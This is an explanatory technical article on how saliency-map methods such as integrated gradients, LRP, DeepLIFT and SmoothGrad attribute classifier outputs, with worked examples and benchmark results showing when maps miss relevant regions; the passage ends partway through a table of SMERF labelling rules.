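# When saliency maps highlight the wrong image regions: integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and related methods

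## How the methods turn a network into a heat map

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heat map, is a coloured overlay on an image. It gives each pixel a number meant to express how much that pixel contributed to one output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for the class "baseball bat". Stronger colour marks a higher number. People want these maps because a classifier computes each score with millions of multiplications and additions, too many for anyone to work out the reason for the score from the arithmetic.

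Developers use the maps to look for faults in a classifier. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that doctors could use them too. A network that predicts a condition from a scan could also show which part of the scan led to the prediction, which would help the doctor allow for the network's weaknesses. Researchers have already used such maps in pathology. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes heat maps for tissue-image classifiers, with red pixels in favour of a class and blue pixels against it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also list regulators, managers and end users as audiences, and mention accident inquiries that have to establish why a system failed.

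A map that highlights the wrong region can harm the people who rely on it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) gives the example of a network that recognises baseball bats in photographs. Because these photographs tend to contain a hitter and a glove too, the network may have learned to recognise those instead of the bat. A correct map would then colour the hitter and the glove, and a developer would learn that the network is likely to miss a bat leaning against a garage wall. If the map wrongly coloured the bat, she would see what she hoped to see and release the network.

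The methods date from 2013 to 2017 and are still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out their formulas side by side, and recent work such as *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes the older LRP rules.

### The gradient and its variants

Write f(x) for the class score of image x, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers this rate for all pixels together: a pass forward computes the score, and a pass back multiplies the local slopes layer by layer down to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed in 2013 to display the result as a picture:

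Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Some versions keep the sign. Gradient×input multiplies the signed rate by the pixel's own value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The first formula, the gradient, gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, while the second, gradient×input, gives the amount each input contributes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investor who puts 100,000 dollars into one asset and 1,000 into another. Capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second asset. Gradient×input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital came from the first. Explaining a class score usually requires the amount. In images, however, multiplying by the input means that a black pixel always scores 0, because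 its value is 0.

Raw gradient maps of photographs look like scattered noise, because the slope of a deep network jumps about over tiny changes to the image. Smilkov and colleagues responded in 2017 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over N copies of the image, each with fresh random noise nₛ:

Rᵢ = (1/N) · Σₛ ∂f(x + nₛ)/∂xᵢ

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as about 50 copies and noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. Some implementations average absolute values instead of signed ones, which changes what the map means. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function.

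Deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass itself, at the network's ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the commonest switch in image networks: it outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. On the way back, the ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on during the forward pass. Deconvnet ignores the forward pass and zeroes every negative signal. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Four ReLUs with made-up values show the effect:

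| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way forward | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Signal arriving on the way back | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient lets through | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet lets through | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation lets through | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeroing produces clean pictures but discards information. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that both methods can fail to mark inputs that count against the class. Guided backpropagation's maps also change little when someone randomises the network's later layers.

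### Saturation, and the path from a reference image

A slope at one point can be a poor guide to how the score got there. Take a network with a single input and the output

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

The function 1 − exp(−5x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.918 at x = 0.5 and 0.993 at x = 1. By then the curve has flattened, which is called saturation, and the gradient is only 5·exp(−5) = 0.034. Gradient×input is also 0.034, about a thirtieth of the rise it is supposed to account for. Averaging over noisy copies hardly helps: with noise of standard deviation 0.15, SmoothGrad gives 0.045. In a network of ReLUs, saturation can be total. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is exactly zero, so the only input gets no credit for the output. They argue that the same defect pushes gradient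 maps of photographs towards irrelevant features.

Their answer, integrated gradients, needs a second image for comparison. This reference image x′ stands for "no information" and is often all black (papers usually call it the baseline). The method fades the actual image in from the reference along a straight line and collects the gradients on the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

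Integrated gradients averages the pixel's gradient over all stages of the fade, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. For the saturating example with reference 0, the gradients at five stages, x = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, are 3.03, 1.12, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.953. Twenty stages give 0.991, and the exact integral is 0.993, which is the full rise of the curve. The curve is steep only near the reference, so the gradient at the actual image doesn't reflect the steep part. On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image.

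That the sum came out at the full rise is no accident. As the image fades in, the score changes at each moment by the sum over pixels of gradient times pixel change. Adding up these changes from start to finish must give the total change of the score, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the black image has a class score near zero, the pixel scores add up to roughly the class score of x. Any route from x′ to x gives completeness, but different routes can divide the same total differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to pixels with equal values and interchangeable roles in the network. The user still has to choose the reference image, and the map depends on that choice.

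### Rules that hand a score down layer by layer

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does not use derivatives. LRP starts with the class score at the top of the network and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. A propagation rule determines how to divide each share. The shares in each layer should add up to the same total, a principle called conservation.

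Let aⱼ be the activation (the output value) of neuron j in the lower layer and wⱼₖ the weight of its connection to neuron k above. Neuron j then supplies zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to neuron k, which adds up what it receives, plus a constant bₖ, its bias, to get zₖ. The ε rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ))] · Rₖ

The method divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the total zₖ gets a share with the opposite sign to the neuron's score. The small number ε serves only to keep the fraction from becoming too large when zₖ is close to zero, but it absorbs a little of the score each time.

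The other common rule, α1β0, counts only the positive supplies z⁺ⱼₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [z⁺ⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ z⁺ⱼ′ₖ] · Rₖ

It is the simplest member of a family of rules in which α weights the positive contributions and β the negative ones. Papers use two conventions for the sign of β. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1, as does *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) flips the sign of β and requires α − β = 1, and *EVO-LRP* does the same. The two conventions agree when α = 1 and β = 0. With these values, the rule gives only scores of zero or above when the class score is positive and the activations are non-negative, as they are after ReLUs, so its maps cannot show evidence against a class.

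DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, combines the layer-by-layer procedure with a reference image. It runs both images through the network and records, for every neuron, the difference Δ between its two activations. It then explains the difference in the output by the differences below it. The working quantity is the multiplier, the contribution of an input divided by that input's own difference. Multipliers chain from layer to layer as derivatives do, but over finite steps. In the linear parts of the network the multiplier is just the weight. At a nonlinear function g with input x and output y, the Rescale rule sets it to

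m = Δy / Δx

If we treat the saturating curve above as one such function, this gives 0.993/1, which captures the whole rise in a single step. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale gives the same scores as integrated gradients within one layer. Across several layers the scores can differ, because the chain rule does not generally hold for finite steps. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless measured very high agreement between the two methods on most of the networks they tried.

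RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule, treats the positive part Δx⁺ and the negative part Δx⁻ of a neuron's input separately. With x⁰ for the input at the reference image,

Δy⁺ = ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰)] + ½[g(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − g(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

and Δy⁻ follows from swapping the plus and minus signs on the Δx terms. The rule measures what the positive part does when it arrives before the negative part, and what it does when it arrives after, and takes the mean.

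The rules differ even on a single neuron. Suppose its output is ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂), with both inputs at 1 and both reference values at 0. The neuron then outputs 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 |
| LRP, ε rule (ε near 0) | 3 | −2 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 3 | −2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 2 | −1 |

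Every row sums to 1. RevealCancel gives values other than 3 and −2 because x₂ has no positive input to cancel when it is added first, so the neuron, which is off at 0, stays off at −2.

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT and aims at the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. To find a pixel's Shapley value, switch the pixels from their reference values to their actual values one after another, note how much the output moves when this pixel's turn comes, and average over all possible orders. The number of orders is hopeless for an image. DeepSHAP therefore takes DeepLIFT's multipliers mᵢ as a cheap substitute and averages over several reference images:

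Rᵢ = mean over x′ of mᵢ(x, x′) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Sarpong and Commey write that DeepSHAP's approximation of Shapley values is exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. The neuron in the table is a counterexample. x₁ adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −1. RevealCancel gives these values, but DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule, the version Sarpong and Commey describe, gives 3 and −2.

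### Which methods are complete, and which coincide

| Method | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvnet, guided backpropagation | nothing in particular |
| Gradient×input | f(x) in a ReLU network without biases; otherwise nothing in particular |
| Integrated gradients | f(x) − f(x′), up to the error of the numerical sum |
| LRP, ε rule | f(x), less what ε and the biases absorb |
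| LRP, α1β0 rule | f(x), if the rule gives the biases no share |
| DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(x′), unless the network multiplies signals together |
| DeepSHAP | f(x) minus the average output over the reference images, with the same exception |

In the original LRP paper, Bach and colleagues show that the basic rule passes only the fraction 1 − bₖ/zₖ of each neuron's score to the layer below, so a neuron that gets half its activation from its bias loses half its score. Summaries often leave out this loss and list LRP as complete, as Sarpong and Commey do.

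In a ReLU network without biases, LRP with the ε rule produces the same map as gradient×input, up to the effect of ε. Suppose neuron k has the score aₖ·∂f/∂aₖ, which is gradient×input at its layer. If its ReLU is on, aₖ equals zₖ, so the division by zₖ in the rule cancels. Neuron j in the layer below then gets the score aⱼ·Σₖ wⱼₖ·∂f/∂aₖ, which is gradient×input at that layer. Repeating this step down to the input gives the gradient×input map. Ancona and colleagues prove the equality, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives it in another way. The equality also holds with biases if the denominator includes them, as it does in the formula above, but the scores then no longer sum to the output.

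Ancona and colleagues also show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same map as this group when the reference image is black and the network has no biases. Integrated gradients does too, because dimming the whole image scales every ReLU's input by the same factor. No ReLU switches on or off between black and the actual image, so the gradient stays constant along the way. All four methods produce the same map on such a network, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. Most practical networks have biases, and on these the methods differ. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input just above 10, which makes the output barely above zero. Gradient×input credits the input with slightly more than 10 and assigns −10 to the bias, whereas Rescale credits the input with only the tiny increase in output.

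Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels, so it doesn't guarantee that a map is correct. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a decomposition that satisfies their own conservation rule but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it. The division can also depend on the network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT can each produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every input. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only the gradients of the function the network computes.

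### Scoring a map against known regions

To test a map, an evaluator needs to know the relevant regions, which are the parts of the image that the output depends on. These regions serve as the ground truth, and three measures of their overlap with the map are common.

The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside a relevant region. Ordinary photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so it is easy to score a hit by luck. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing at the centre already does well.

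Intersection-over-union first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels in both the mask and the ground truth by the number in either. A value above 0.5 conventionally counts as correct. Kim and colleagues adopt that limit and call it lenient for the simple artificial images they use. The measure gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, although a network may need only a small part of it.

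Arras and colleagues therefore introduced mass accuracy, the share of the map's total score that falls inside the relevant regions. A map can score well without covering those regions completely. The evaluator first has to make signed scores non-negative, for example by squaring them. If 400 of a picture's 40,000 pixels are relevant, a map that spreads its score evenly gets 0.01, which is the baseline for comparison.

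All three measures can mislead when the output depends on two regions together. Suppose those regions are the hitter, who covers 300 pixels, and the glove, which covers 100. A map that evenly colours the whole hitter and nothing else passes all three tests even though it misses the glove. It wins the pointing game, has a mass accuracy of 1, and reaches an intersection-over-union of 300/400 = 0.75. A map of the glove alone does just as well on the pointing game and mass accuracy, and only its intersection-over-union is low, at 0.25.

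### The expected region and the actual one

Most evaluations on photographs take their ground truth from boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the named object. People expect the network to use that region, but it may not, even if its answers are usually correct. For example, it can identify a bat from the hitter. Arras and colleagues recall that good classifiers are known to miss a cow on a beach and to report a herd of sheep on a lush hillside that has none. For the second picture, a faithful map would colour the hillside. In a photograph that does contain sheep, the same network's score may still depend largely on the grass, and a comparison with outlines of the sheep would then penalise the faithful map.

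Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly put some of the score on the leaf beneath it. Either the network uses the leaf or the method is at fault, and we can't tell which from the map alone. The soup photograph in *Saliency Maps* raises the same problem. SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM, another method, highlights an egg and the upper part of the bowl. Either map could plausibly explain the label "soup bowl".

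Judging maps by eye makes this worse. People prefer maps that match their own idea of the object, and Ancona and colleagues warn that this penalises methods that may reflect the network more closely. The bias favours any method that outlines prominent objects, whether or not the network depends on them.

To control what the network learns, Kim and colleagues generate simple images, label them by a rule they choose and train a network on them. They then compare its outputs on new images that differ in a single object. If adding or removing the object changes the output whenever the rule depends on it, and not otherwise, they have grounds to treat the regions the rule uses as the ones the network uses.

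## Two inputs combined: the methods worked by hand

Most of these methods agree on a network that only adds up weighted inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all produce exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero reference. They can differ when a network combines its inputs in other ways, as an example with two inputs shows.

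The following network computes the smaller of two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = min(x₁, x₂)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two image patches, so the output is high only if both are bright. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the ReLU outputs 2, and f = 3 − 2 = 1. The reference is black, (0, 0), where the output is 0. Blackening either patch alone also reduces the output to 0, since min(0, 1) and min(3, 0) are both 0. Both patches are therefore relevant, and this ground truth follows from the formula without any assumption about what a network has learned.

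| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient×input | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, ε rule (ε near 0) | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Only RevealCancel and the Shapley value give both patches a substantial score. Every row still has perfect mass accuracy, because all of the score lies on relevant patches.

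### Where one of the patches drops out

x₁ affects the output by two routes. The direct route has slope +1 and the route through the ReLU has slope −1, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0. x₂ has only the route through the ReLU, where two minus signs make +1. Multiplying by the inputs gives 3·0 = 0 and 1·1 = 1.

LRP's ε rule produces the same cancellation by dividing each score in proportion to the inputs' contributions. The output of 1 consists of 3 from x₁ and −2 from the ReLU, so x₁ gets 3 and the ReLU gets −2. The ReLU's input of 2 consists of 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so its score of −2 splits into −3 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. In total, x₁ gets 3 − 3 = 0. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule computes a multiplier of 2/2 = 1 at the ReLU, which equals the slope there, so x₁'s contributions cancel again.

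The gradient describes the function only near the input. Integrated gradients was meant to fix this, but it doesn't help in this case. The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) runs through the points (3α, α). After the origin, x₂ is always the smaller input, so the gradient is (0, 1) along the line and its average is also (0, 1). The output does respond to x₁ where x₁ is smaller, but the line never passes through that region.

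SmoothGrad does reach some of them. A noisy copy has slope 1 for x₁ only if the noise closes the gap of 2 and makes x₁ smaller than x₂. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each patch, the difference between the two noise values has standard deviation √2, so this happens with probability 0.079, which is x₁'s score. A standard deviation of 1 is a third of the brightness range in this example, more than the usual 10 to 20 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 17 per cent of the range, x₁'s score falls to 0.002.

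Guided backpropagation and the α1β0 rule instead assign zero to x₂. Guided backpropagation sets the signal of −1 arriving at the ReLU to zero, so only the direct route from x₁ remains. Under the α1β0 rule, x₁ gets the whole score because the 3 from x₁ is the only positive contribution to the output. The result is the same in an ordinary layered network, which has no direct route and would carry x₁ through its own unit, ReLU(x₁).

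These two results also depend on how someone happened to wire the network. For brightness values of zero or more, the minimum can equally be written as

f(x₁, x₂) = ½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

In this version guided backpropagation gives (½, ½), but only because the wiring carries the positive signal back through the sum to both patches. The α1β0 rule gives (¾, ¼), in proportion to the brightness of the patches. The other rows of the table don't change.

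### Why completeness allows this, and whether it is an error

Completeness requires the two scores to sum to 1, the change in output. The pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (½, ½) all satisfy it, as would (−5, 6).

Sundararajan and colleagues also require what they call sensitivity. If the image and the reference differ in only one input, and the outputs differ, then that input must get a non-zero score. The requirement doesn't apply in the example because both patches differ from the reference. It would apply if the reference were (0, 1), where the second patch is already lit. Integrated gradients would then give (1, 0), the reverse of its result with a black reference.

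Symmetry doesn't help either. Swapping the two patches doesn't change min(x₁, x₂), but symmetry guarantees equal scores only for inputs with equal values, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply at (3, 1).

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case, using the minimum at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, the "critical variable", while the Shapley value gives each input a half. They considered the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". One argument for (0, 1) is that x₂ currently limits the output, since brightening x₁ from 3 to 4 changes nothing, whereas brightening x₂ from 1 to 2 doubles the output. They also had practical objections to the Shapley value. It requires outputs for mixtures of the image and the reference, such as (3, 0), and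 in a real network such mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data.

But someone reading a heat map usually wants to know which regions the output depends on, and for that purpose (0, 1) is wrong. It leaves x₁ uncoloured, although blackening x₁ would remove the output. The answer is also unstable, because a small change in one patch's brightness can move all the colour from one patch to the other. With x₂ at 1, integrated gradients gives (0, 1) when x₁ is 1.1 and (0.9, 0) when x₁ is 0.9.

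### The reason for RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed RevealCancel because of this function. They work through the same network and call the Rescale result misleading, since it can hide that both inputs matter. They trace the problem to the ReLU, whose output x₂ affects only by cancelling part of x₁. If x₁ were 0, there would be nothing to cancel. Rescale credits x₂ with the cancellation but does not account for the fact that the cancellation depends on x₁. They add that gradients, gradient×input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients also give all the credit to a single input.

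RevealCancel splits the ReLU's input into the +3 from x₁ and the −1 from x₂, and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added. The +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if added first and by 2 if added second, so its average effect is 2.5. The −1 has no effect if added first and lowers the output by 1 if added second, so its average effect is −0.5. The ReLU enters f with a minus sign, so x₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. For any two non-negative inputs, the rule gives each half the minimum.

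Shrikumar and colleagues then checked whether the problem occurs in a trained network, using simulated DNA rather than images. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two short patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a network to predict separately whether each sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both. The ground truth for the third prediction was the location of both patterns, which assumes that the network had learned the rule.

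In sequences with both patterns, gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 site a total score of zero or less for the "both" question. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the last layer never did this. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never did either, but it gave TAL1 positive scores on the question about GATA1 alone. The loss of one partner that the hand calculation predicts therefore also occurs in a trained network, but only occasionally, whereas it occurs every time in the two-patch network.

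RevealCancel has a drawback of its own. Take a unit ReLU(x − 2) that receives +3 from one input and −2 from another. Its total input is 1, below the threshold, so it outputs 0, the same as at the reference. Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0. RevealCancel gives them +½ and −½, because the +3 alone would have switched the unit on. If the below-threshold total was only noise, the map now contains noise. In the DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner maps by using Rescale in the two lower layers and RevealCancel only in the last. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse.

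### What DeepSHAP programs compute

Most people who run DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP today don't get RevealCancel. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the code page of the method's inventors, says that DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum lack the rule, and gives the minimum as an example of what the rule is for. According to the documentation of Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, its DeepLIFT supports only Rescale. Captum's version of DeepSHAP uses Rescale too. With a single black reference, these programs return (0, 1) for the two-patch network, although the Shapley value that DeepSHAP is meant to approximate is (½, ½).

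Two things can change the result. One is the set of references. SHAP, the library in which DeepSHAP originated, averages the scores over a background dataset. Suppose that dataset contains (0, 0) and (0, 2). Against (0, 2), the ReLU's input rises by 4 and its output by 2, so the multiplier is ½ and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Averaging these with the scores for (0, 0), which are 0 and 1, gives (0.75, 0.25). x₁ now has most of the score, although the network and the image are unchanged.

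The other is how a programmer writes the minimum. For operations that take two varying inputs, including PyTorch's built-in minimum, Captum has a separate rule that gives each input its Shapley value. According to a comment in Captum's code, SHAP's DeepExplainer splits such operations the same way. Replacing x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with a single call to the minimum function therefore changes the map from (0, 1) to (½, ½) without changing any of the network's outputs.

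### A product counts the output twice

Multiplication is another way to require both patches. With f = x₁·x₂ at (3, 1), the output is 3, and blackening either patch reduces it to 0, as before.

The gradient with respect to each input is the other input's value, so the gradient is (1, 3). Noise with a mean of zero leaves the average gradient unchanged, so SmoothGrad also gives (1, 3). Gradient×input gives 3·1 = 3 and 1·3 = 3. Each patch gets the whole output, which is reasonable for either patch alone, because blackening it would remove all 3. But the scores add up to 6, twice the output. For a product of n inputs, they would add up to n times the output. If a network adds a product to ordinary weighted inputs, the product's patches will look too important compared with the others.

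Integrated gradients corrects this. Along the line (3α, α), the gradient is (α, 3α), which averages to (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying these averages by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives 1.5 for each patch, and the sum is 3. The Shapley values are the same, since whichever patch is added second contributes the full 3. DeepLIFT's published rules don't cover products, only weighted sums and functions of a single input, but Captum's two-input rule also gives (1.5, 1.5).

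Integrated gradients marks both patches correctly on a product but misses one on a minimum, although either function is a reasonable way to express "both patches must be bright". It misses one because the minimum responds to only one input at a time, whereas the product responds to both everywhere along the line.

### Exclusive-or leaves a blank map

Exclusive-or is 1 if exactly one of two patches is bright and 0 if both are bright or both are dark:

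f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂

At (1, 1) the output is 0. Blackening either patch changes it to 1, so both patches are relevant.

| Method | Product at (3, 1) | Exclusive-or at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (1, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| Gradient×input | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT with Captum's two-input rule | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
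| Output minus output at the black reference | 3 | 0 |

For integrated gradients, each patch's gradient along the line is 1 − 2α. It is positive until the image is half faded in and negative afterwards, so the two halves cancel exactly. For the Shapley value, a patch adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, which averages to zero. Both methods therefore return a blank map, even though changing either patch would reverse the answer.

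Completeness contributes to the failure this time. The output is 0 at both the image and the reference, so the scores must sum to 0, and since the two patches are symmetric, each must get exactly 0. Gradient×input doesn't have this constraint and gives (−1, −1), which correctly indicates that dimming either patch would raise the output. Integrated gradients also gives each patch 0 for the opposite class, "both patches the same", because that class's output is 1 at both the image and the reference.

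A different reference helps. Against (1, 0), integrated gradients gives (0, −1), and against (0, 1) it gives (−1, 0). Averaging over all four combinations of bright and dark, as DeepSHAP might do, gives −¼ for each patch. At the image (1, 0), however, a black reference fails for a different reason. The output is 1 and the scores are (1, 0), so the dark patch scores 0 even though lighting it would turn the output to 0. This happens because the dark patch has the same value as the reference, and integrated gradients multiplies the patch's average gradient by the difference between the two.

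The propagation rules' results again depend on how the network is wired. A ReLU network can compute exclusive-or for fully bright and fully dark patches as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (1, 1) the output is 0, so LRP, which starts from the output, has nothing to distribute. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at the second ReLU and gives (1, 1). It highlights both patches but with the wrong sign, since brightening them lowers the output.

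### Networks for molecules with a known rule

For the minimum network, integrated gradients missed an input because the line never passed through a point where that input mattered. The method can also give a score to an irrelevant input because it matters somewhere along the line, though not at the end. NVIDIA's slides *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning*, which present the same minimum network as a failure case, warn that networks can behave chaotically between the reference and the actual input, especially when DNA letters are encoded as zeros and ones.

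*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, October 2026) traces such errors step by step in networks that take molecules rather than images as input. The networks pass signals between atoms along the chemical bonds, and the researchers set every weight by hand so that each of the 14 networks detects one specific group of atoms. The ground truth is therefore known from the construction, and the networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues stress that studying such networks can show that an error is possible and why it happens, but not how often it occurs in trained networks.

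They counted a map as perfect if every atom of the group scored higher than every other atom. With an output that is 1 if the group is present and 0 otherwise, the gradient and gradient×input did no better than chance on any of the 14 networks, because the output is flat once the group has been found. Integrated gradients gave perfect maps for every molecule tested on 11 of the networks, and for most molecules on the other three. Its worst result was 964 perfect maps out of 1,137, for the group that Matuszek and colleagues call Pattern 4.

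In one Pattern 4 molecule, a carbon atom outside the group scored higher than two atoms inside it. This carbon is one of four attached to a nitrogen atom. One unit in the network checks whether a nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours. It receives a signal from each carbon, formed by multiplying a value for the carbon, a value for the bond and a value for the nitrogen. When integrated gradients has faded the molecule in to the fraction α, all three values equal α and their product is α³. The unit adds up the four signals and subtracts 3:

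ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The unit stays off until α reaches about 0.91. Above that, a small increase in any of the four carbons raises its value. Later units have their own thresholds, so the unit's increase first reaches the output at α ≈ 0.96, and the outside carbon's gradient peaks near 0.98. Integrated gradients adds this spike to the outside carbon's score.

Removing the same carbon from the complete molecule leaves the output at 1, because a separate part of the network handles a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours. The output drops only when the carbon is partly faded, which never happens in a real molecule. The score reflects how the output depends on the carbon at inputs between the reference and the molecule, not at the molecule itself. A slightly darkened photograph is a less strange input than a molecule with 97 per cent of a carbon atom, so the effect may not be the same size in images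 as in molecules.

Matuszek and colleagues then used this finding to build a network on which integrated gradients would fail. The original network for another group, Pattern 12, has one layer, and integrated gradients explained all 9,999 test molecules perfectly. The new version has six layers. The extra layers only copy signals upwards, but each copying step multiplies a signal by the activity of neighbouring atoms. This doesn't change the answer for a complete molecule, where that activity is always present, but it makes every neighbour affect the answer for a faded one. The new network detects the same group, yet the share of perfect maps fell to 7.6 per cent.

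The two versions give the same answers for real molecules but different answers for the faded ones in between, where integrated gradients computes its gradients.

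## Letters and boxes: images whose labelling rule is known

Most of the networks discussed so far had hand-chosen weights. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on trained image classifiers, using their benchmark SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. They wrote seven labelling rules, trained a network on each, and checked whether the saliency maps marked the objects that the rule uses.

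The TextBox dataset consists of 64×64-pixel images with white objects at random positions on a black background. An image can contain a letter (A or B), a 10×10-pixel box and a 4×4-pixel box. Any of these can be absent, so there are twelve possible combinations. The letter stands in for the bat in the baseball photograph, the larger box for the glove and the smaller box for the hitter.

### Seven rules for twelve combinations

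Two rules each depend on a single object. Under the larger-box rule, an image has label 1 if it contains the larger box and label 0 otherwise. Under the letter rule, an image has label 1 if it contains a B and label 0 if it contains an A, and images without a letter have no label.

The other five rules combine objects. The both-boxes rule gives label 1 only to images that contain both boxes. In the remaining four, which Kim and colleagues call CR1 to CR4, one box works as a switch:

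| Rule | Switch | Label if the switch is present | Label if the switch is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1 | smaller box | 1 with the larger box, 0 without it | 1 for B, 0 for A |
| CR2 | larger box | 1 with the smaller box, 0 without it | 1 for B, 0 for A |
| CR3 | smaller box | 1 for B, 0 for A | 1 with the larger box, 0 without it |
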